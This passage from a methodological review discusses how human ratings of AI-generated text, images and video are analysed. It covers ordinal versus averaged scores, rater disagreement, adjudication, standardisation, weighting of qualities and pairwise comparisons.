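Other ordinal checks have agreed with the original analysis. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested whether labels naming a person or an AI as the source changed people's ratings of a comment's logic, and ordinal regressions left its conclusions unchanged. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling conversations, and ordinal regressions supported the direction of the findings from ordinary scores.

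None of these four studies reports that an ordinal analysis changed its main conclusion. However, researchers decide whether to run such a check and whether to publish it. Suppose an ordinal analysis would change the conclusion of one study in ten. If researchers published 30% of the checks that supported their conclusions but only 5% of those that didn't, fewer than 2% of published checks would show a disagreement. Four studies is also a very small sample. Even with no selection, if a quarter of all checks disagreed, there would be a 32% chance of finding no disagreement in four.

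The clearest examples of changed conclusions, such as Kruschke's comparison of two films and Syiem and Velloso's reanalysis of a virtual-reality experiment, come from people who favour ordinal models. These examples are also selected, in the opposite direction, and neither involves generated text. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's GPT-3 story experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the analysis, because they also changed the question.

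Reanalysing a random sample of published evaluations would give a fairer estimate, but this requires researchers to release individual ratings. Researchers can also commit to an ordinal analysis before collecting data, or publish both the linear and ordinal analyses in full. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, reports three linear models rerun as ordinal regressions, with the test statistics and p-values side by side. The reanalysis included ratings of how well viewers understood the captions. Up to 37% of these ratings were at the top of the scale, which made them a harder test for averaging than the quality ratings.

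### Ratings combined with automatic scores

An evaluation may include human ratings and a score from a program. To average them, someone must decide how many points of the score one rating step is worth. Garces Arias and colleagues avoid that decision by comparing systems under every reasonable way of combining the measures.

Researchers collected 50 prompts from Wikipedia and Wikinews articles. A language model, Qwen 2.5, continued each prompt five times, using a different strategy to choose words each time. Including the original human continuation of each prompt, there were 300 texts. Two of the researchers rated each text from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. Each text also received a Q\*Text score, which combines measures of how predictable, varied and coherent the text is.

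Let $V$ be a function that turns a text's three measurements into a single value. The method, generalized stochastic dominance, allows any $V$ that follows two rules:

- A text that is at least as good as another on all three measures can't have a lower value.
- Differences in Q\*Text count as real amounts. If one pair of texts has at least as large a gap in Q\*Text as another pair, and its ratings span the other pair's ratings, its gap in value must be at least as large.

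One strategy dominates another if its average value is at least as high for every allowed $V$. This is ordinary stochastic dominance when there is a single human rating and no automatic score, and a comparison of averages when there is only Q\*Text. The strategies that no other strategy strictly dominates form the "front", and the method can't rank them against each other.

Garces Arias and colleagues tested whether human writing belonged to this front and found that it did at the 5% level, meaning that none of the five machine strategies was better than human writing on every reasonable weighting. The test didn't show that human writing was better than any of the machine strategies, and it didn't rank them. The result would no longer be significant if more than one of the 50 prompts came from a different population from the rest.

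A system can stay in the front fairly easily, because the allowed functions include one that gives a text a value of 1 if the first rater scored it 5 ("excellent") and 0 otherwise. If human writing received the largest share of 5s from either rater, no other strategy could dominate it in the sample, however badly it did on the other measures. Adding more raters as separate measures makes dominance even harder. The two raters agreed only moderately (weighted kappa 0.324, where 1 is perfect agreement), although 83% of their ratings were within one point of each other.

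Treating Q\*Text as a true numerical scale is also doubtful. Its designers chose its settings to maximise its rank correlation with human ratings, so stretching part of the scale would have fitted the ratings just as well. There is therefore no more reason to assume that equal differences in Q\*Text represent equal differences in quality than to assume this of the steps between labels such as "fair" and "good".

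### When raters disagree in kind

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two people responding to a statement about a text. One disagrees and the other strongly agrees. With the four possible answers coded 1 to 4, their average is 3, or "agree", which neither person chose. Averaging treats the difference between their answers as error around a shared opinion, but they may want different things from the text.

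Hashemi and colleagues built a system that predicts how each of 24 trained raters would score a conversation with a chatbot. It starts from a language model's answers to nine questions about the conversation, then adjusts them using what it has learned about each rater. On 223 conversations between people and chatbots, its typical error in predicting overall satisfaction was 0.42 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.60 without the adjustments for individual raters.

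Hashemi and colleagues recommend keeping both the average and the separate predictions. A developer can use the average to find conversations that most people would dislike, and the separate predictions to find those that only certain people would. They acknowledge that the average still depends on the numbers used to code the ratings.

Some disagreement between raters is only about how to use the scale. In one experiment, the system received each rater's real answers to the eight more detailed questions and predicted their overall satisfaction. Treating all raters alike raised the error from 0.29 to 0.39. Adding a conversion for each rater, which could stretch the scale but not change the order of the scores, lowered the error to 0.30 but recovered only about half of the lost correlation with the real scores. The raters therefore used the numbers differently, but they also seem to have disagreed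 about what makes a conversation satisfying.

Differences in taste can make a ranking depend on who takes part. Suppose beginners rate chatbot P "fair" and chatbot Q "good", while experts rate P "fair" and Q "poor". With the usual codes, P averages 3 whatever the mix of raters, but Q averages 3.2 if 60% of them are beginners and 2.8 if 40% are. An ordinal regression with a random effect for each rater doesn't solve this, because it only allows some people to be stricter than others about both chatbots. The researcher has to let preferences differ between the groups in the model, or report each group's results separately.

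Average scores can be very stable despite this kind of disagreement. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), agreement between individual ratings of coherence was only 0.22, but the systems' average scores in two halves of the data correlated at 0.96. Averaging the ratings of other people from the same population would probably rank the systems in much the same way, but many of those people might not share the preferences behind the ranking.

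Raters can also disagree because one noticed something the others missed. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) looked at 19 papers in medical journals that used Likert ratings to assess ChatGPT, and found that nine used them to rate factual correctness or completeness. Suppose two doctors give an answer a 5 and a third gives it a 1 after spotting a dangerous dose. The average is 3.7, but the median, which treats the ratings as ordinal, is 5 and therefore even more misleading.

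For a similar reason, Hashemi and colleagues suggest that lawyers searching for evidence might use the highest predicted relevance score from any trusted reviewer instead of the average. A hospital could flag every answer that any doctor rates 1. Neither rule uses the distances between categories. Letting the three doctors discuss the answer would be better still, since the two who gave it a 5 would probably change their minds.

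## Ratings of generated images and video

Researchers evaluating generated images, unlike those evaluating speech, long preferred comparisons to ratings. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers, most of them from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen used only automatic measures. Of the 20 that used human raters, ten had them choose the best of two or more images, nine had them rank several images, and three used three- or five-point ratings. These counts add up to 22, so some papers evidently used more than one method. Eighteen of the 20 gave the number of images, 11 gave the number of raters, and four gave the number of ratings per image. None reported how well the raters agreed.

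Ratings are more common in datasets built for testing image generators. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven earlier collections of human judgments about how well images match their prompts. Four used only ratings, two used only side-by-side choices and one used only questions about what the image contained. Several newer benchmarks report agreement between raters, but these are papers about evaluation, so they don't show whether papers that introduce new models have improved.

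### Wording and choice of raters

Otani and colleagues also tested how wording affects ratings. Crowdworkers rated 200 images, half of them real photographs and half made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, on fidelity (how much an image looks like a real photo) and alignment (how well it matches the text). With typical five-point labels, agreement was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18 for fidelity and 0.07 for alignment. More specific wording raised these to 0.39 and 0.26. The fidelity question changed along with its labels, so the labels alone don't explain the gain in agreement on fidelity. The typical version asked about general quality, and the specific one asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated, which should be easier to agree on when half of the images are real.

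The average ratings depended on who the raters were. Mechanical Turk workers with good approval records gave the Stable Diffusion images an average fidelity of 3.81, while workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification gave them 2.65. Ratings of the real photographs fell much less, from 4.78 to 4.58, so the gap between real and generated images roughly doubled, from 0.97 to 1.93. Chiang and colleagues saw a similar change when they screened listeners.

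Stable Diffusion sometimes beat real photographs on alignment by chance when each image had few ratings. Otani and colleagues suggest a lead of more than 0.5 points as a conservative standard. They are less clear about how many images are needed, giving the minimum for a stable ranking as 500 samples in one place and 100 prompts in another.

### Settling disagreements before averaging

Some evaluators review large disagreements before they compute a score. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators get facts right, such as how a lens bends light. Three people rated each image from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent") on image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction. All three agreed in 57% of cases, and their ratings differed by one category in 30%. The other 13%, where ratings differed by two or more categories, were reviewed and adjudicated before the mean opinion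 score (MOS) was computed.

Suppose a diagram of a lens gets 5, 5 and 1 because only the third rater noticed that the light bends the wrong way. If the other two accept the objection in review and change their ratings to 1, the average falls from 3.67 to 1, but if the third rater changes to 5 instead, it rises to 5. An image that all three rate 4 could end up ahead of the diagram or behind it. When raters disagree about aesthetics, there may be no error to find, and making them agree replaces a real difference in taste with one side's opinion.

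Adjudication also changes the distribution. Split ratings such as 5, 5 and 1 disappear, and many of the lowest ratings disappear too if lone dissenters usually give way. Calculating the share of "bad" ratings or fitting an ordinal regression then means analysing the panel's decisions instead of people's separate judgments. The final ratings are also no longer independent, so an ordinary confidence interval will be too narrow. Yu and colleagues calculated agreement from the initial ratings (alpha 0.72), so adjudication did not affect that figure. However, the raters could all see a language model's verdicts on the facts in each image, which may have made them agree more.

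The rule for choosing which cases to review also treats the steps between categories as equal. A case rated 3 and 5 is always reviewed and a case rated 1 and 2 never is, even if raters see a larger difference between "bad" and "poor" than between "fair" and "excellent".

For *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), researchers collected three more ratings when the first three differed by two points or more. The extra ratings show whether anyone else agreed with the dissenter, and the dissent stays in the data if the researchers keep all six ratings. For *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), researchers used the median of three ratings as the final label. That median doesn't depend on the numbers assigned to the response options, but an average of many such medians would.

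### Standardising each rater's scores

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Talker*, studied 10,457 videos of talking heads, each made by animating an AI-generated portrait to match recorded speech. Twenty-five people rated every video. To correct for differences in how they used the scale, the researchers converted each rating $s_{ij}$, from rater $i$ for video $j$, to a z-score:

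$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rater's ratings. The researchers then excluded unreliable raters, rescaled the z-scores to run from 0 to 5, and averaged them for each video.

Three invented raters who judge the same four videos show what this corrects:

| Rater | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Standardised scores |
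|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.82 | −1.22, 0, 0, 1.22 |
| Lenient | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.82 | −1.22, 0, 0, 1.22 |
| Uses the whole scale | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 3 | 1.63 | −1.22, 0, 0, 1.22 |

Subtracting each rater's average removes differences in severity, and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in spread. Neither step changes the relative sizes of the gaps between categories, because each applies the same adjustment to all of a rater's scores. If a rater gives one system a 5 and a 2, and another system two 4s, the second system leads by 4.0 to 3.5. If the five categories are instead coded 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, the first system leads by 21.5 to 16. Standardising changes neither result, so it can't test whether the gaps are equal. Assuming that they are may do little harm here, since evenly spaced thresholds fitted photograph ratings fairly well in Saupe and colleagues'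 analysis of KonIQ-10k.

Standardising can also exaggerate small differences. If someone rates 99 videos 3 and one video 4, the 4 becomes 9.9 standard deviations above their average. Like Raban's method, standardising also assumes that all raters see videos of similar quality, which was true here because every rater scored every video.

The final scores do not show whether people liked the videos. Zhou and colleagues note that most videos scored around 3 out of 5 and take this as a sign that some of the animation methods meet users' expectations. But standardising sets every rater's average to 0, whatever they thought of the videos, and the rescaling then determines where that 0 falls between 0 and 5. If everyone had rated every video one point lower, the final scores would have been the same.

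### Averaging realism, prompt match and aesthetics

Image evaluators often ask separate questions about whether a picture matches the prompt, looks real and is attractive. In the main experiment by Otani and colleagues, crowdworkers rated images that four generators made from 1,000 photo captions. The researchers reported fidelity and alignment separately, and the last column shows what happens if we average them:

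| Generator | Fidelity | Alignment | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 4.35 | 3.72 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3.55 | 2.87 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2.96 | 2.76 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 | 2.75 |

Stable Diffusion has the highest average rating on both qualities, so it ranks first however they are weighted. Among the other three models, GLIDE has the highest average for fidelity, followed by CogView2 and LAFITE, and the order is reversed for the other quality. If the two qualities are weighted equally, CogView2 has the highest combined average of the three. It stays ahead of the other two as long as fidelity has between 30% and 61% of the weight. LAFITE leads the three when fidelity has less weight than that, and GLIDE leads when it has more.

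Averaging ratings across qualities such as fidelity and alignment assumes that the steps within each scale are equal, and also that one step of fidelity is worth one step of alignment at every level of both. A medical illustrator wouldn't accept the second assumption, since beautiful colours don't make up for a misplaced kidney.

Researchers don't always treat ratings consistently as ordinal. *TextCanvasBench* (2026) measured agreement with the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, but then averaged the same ratings over three raters and four qualities with equal weights.

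Yu and colleagues avoid choosing weights by asking for a separate rating of overall satisfaction. They argue that a serious factual error can outweigh everything else in some tasks, while visual appeal can make up for a small error in others. Their four published examples don't demonstrate this, because in each, the overall rating equals the average of the other five scores, rounded to a whole number. For instance, a Midjourney image with scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.4, has an overall rating of 2.

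Software produces three of those five scores. It converts $S$, the proportion of requirements an image meets, to the rating scale with the formula $1 + 4S$. An image that meets three quarters of its factual requirements gets a 4, which is also the human rating for "good". The formula keeps images in the same order as $S$, but a 4 from software and a 4 from a person don't necessarily represent equal quality.

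When scores for several qualities are averaged with equal weights, the qualities on which systems differ more have more influence on the ranking. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 video generators on clips with several shots. Software scored visual quality, motion, adherence to the script and consistency between shots, and the final score was the plain average. The generators differed much more in following the script than in aesthetics, so the ranking by aesthetic score had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking. The researchers also tried 20,000 random sets of weights, and one of the same two generators came first in 98% of them. Evaluators who average human ratings across qualities could also test their rankings with random weights.

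### Counting votes

Other image researchers count choices instead of averaging category codes. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked which of two image generators produced more varied pictures of a concept, such as apples of different colours. Raters compared sets of images, as in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's DALL-E test, with eight images in each set. Five people judged each pair of sets, and the researchers took the most common answer. They then combined the ten comparisons for each concept into one result, counted the concepts each generator won, and used a binomial test to test whether the split differed from 50–50. If none of the 86 concepts were tied, a generator would need to win at least 53 for a significant result at the 5% level.

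This method needs no assumption about spacing, but taking the most common answer can make a modest preference look overwhelming. Suppose 60% of raters would find generator A more varied in any comparison, and nobody calls the two equal. A majority of five raters then favours A in 68% of comparisons. If each concept goes to the generator that wins more of its ten comparisons, A wins about 82% of concepts and ties on another 12%. The study's raters agreed closely (alpha above 0.8 for every pair of generators), so the exaggeration was probably smaller there.

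The wording of the question had a large effect here too. In a pilot with sets of eight images whose variety the researchers had controlled, raters gave the expected answer 27% of the time when the question didn't name the feature that should vary. Naming it raised this to 53%, and asking raters to count the variants before answering raised it to 78%. Counting also gives the scale a natural unit, because one more colour of apple is the same increase anywhere on it.

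Researchers can count votes separately for each quality. *Alchemist* (2025) took the majority of three votes in each comparison and ran separate binomial tests for prompt relevance, aesthetics, complexity and fidelity. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) had raters choose separately on prompt match, perceptual quality and aesthetics, and allowed ties. Neither method requires weighting the qualities against each other, but anyone who wants a single winner still has to decide which quality matters most.

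### Whether ratings and comparisons agree

*MSBench* includes both ratings and pairwise comparisons. Five people rated videos from 1 to 5 on specific qualities, and Huang and colleagues averaged the ratings into a MOS for each quality. Three people also made 600 judgments about which of two videos was better overall, and a Bradley-Terry model turned these into a ranking of the generators. That ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking by the software's final score. Huang and colleagues also compared each software measure with the MOS for the same quality, but they did not compare the MOS with the pairwise ranking, and nobody rated the videos' overall quality from 1 to 5. The 0.87 therefore doesn't show whether averaged ratings and pairwise comparisons put the generators in the same order.

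Wiles and colleagues compared four ways of judging how well an image matches its prompt. They generated images with Imagen, Muse, SDXL and SD1.5, and had people rate the images from 1 to 5, mark which words of the prompt each image matched, answer questions about each image, and choose the better match of two images. People judged the same images in all four ways. On about 1,000 prompts written to test specific skills, ratings and choices largely agreed about which model was better.

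The order of the models changed on another 1,000 or so prompts from existing datasets, where Imagen had the lowest average rating but beat all three other models in side-by-side choices. Its ratings were significantly lower than those of SDXL and SD1.5, and both of these reversals remained when the researchers kept only the 531 prompts on which raters agreed more.

The "Unsure" answers suggest a more likely explanation for Imagen's lower ratings than uneven spacing on the five-point scale. Marking words doesn't use that scale, and it also put Imagen behind SDXL and SD1.5. In the ratings, people chose "Unsure" for 20% of Imagen's images but only 4% of SDXL's. When marking words, they chose it 44% of the time for Imagen and 20% for SDXL. The option in the rating task was for unclear prompts, and every model had the same prompts, so the rates should have been similar. Different raters may have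 judged different models, or used the option differently. When people answered questions about the images, the "Unsure" rates were nearly equal (31% and 32%), and Imagen was not significantly worse than SDXL.

Side-by-side choices were not clearly more reliable than ratings. Agreement between raters was below 0.5 in six of the 12 comparisons between models, but in only one of eight cases for ratings. On the more reliable prompts from both sets, Wiles and colleagues found that the image with the better rating won the direct comparison 71% of the time. The two methods without a five-point scale did about equally well.
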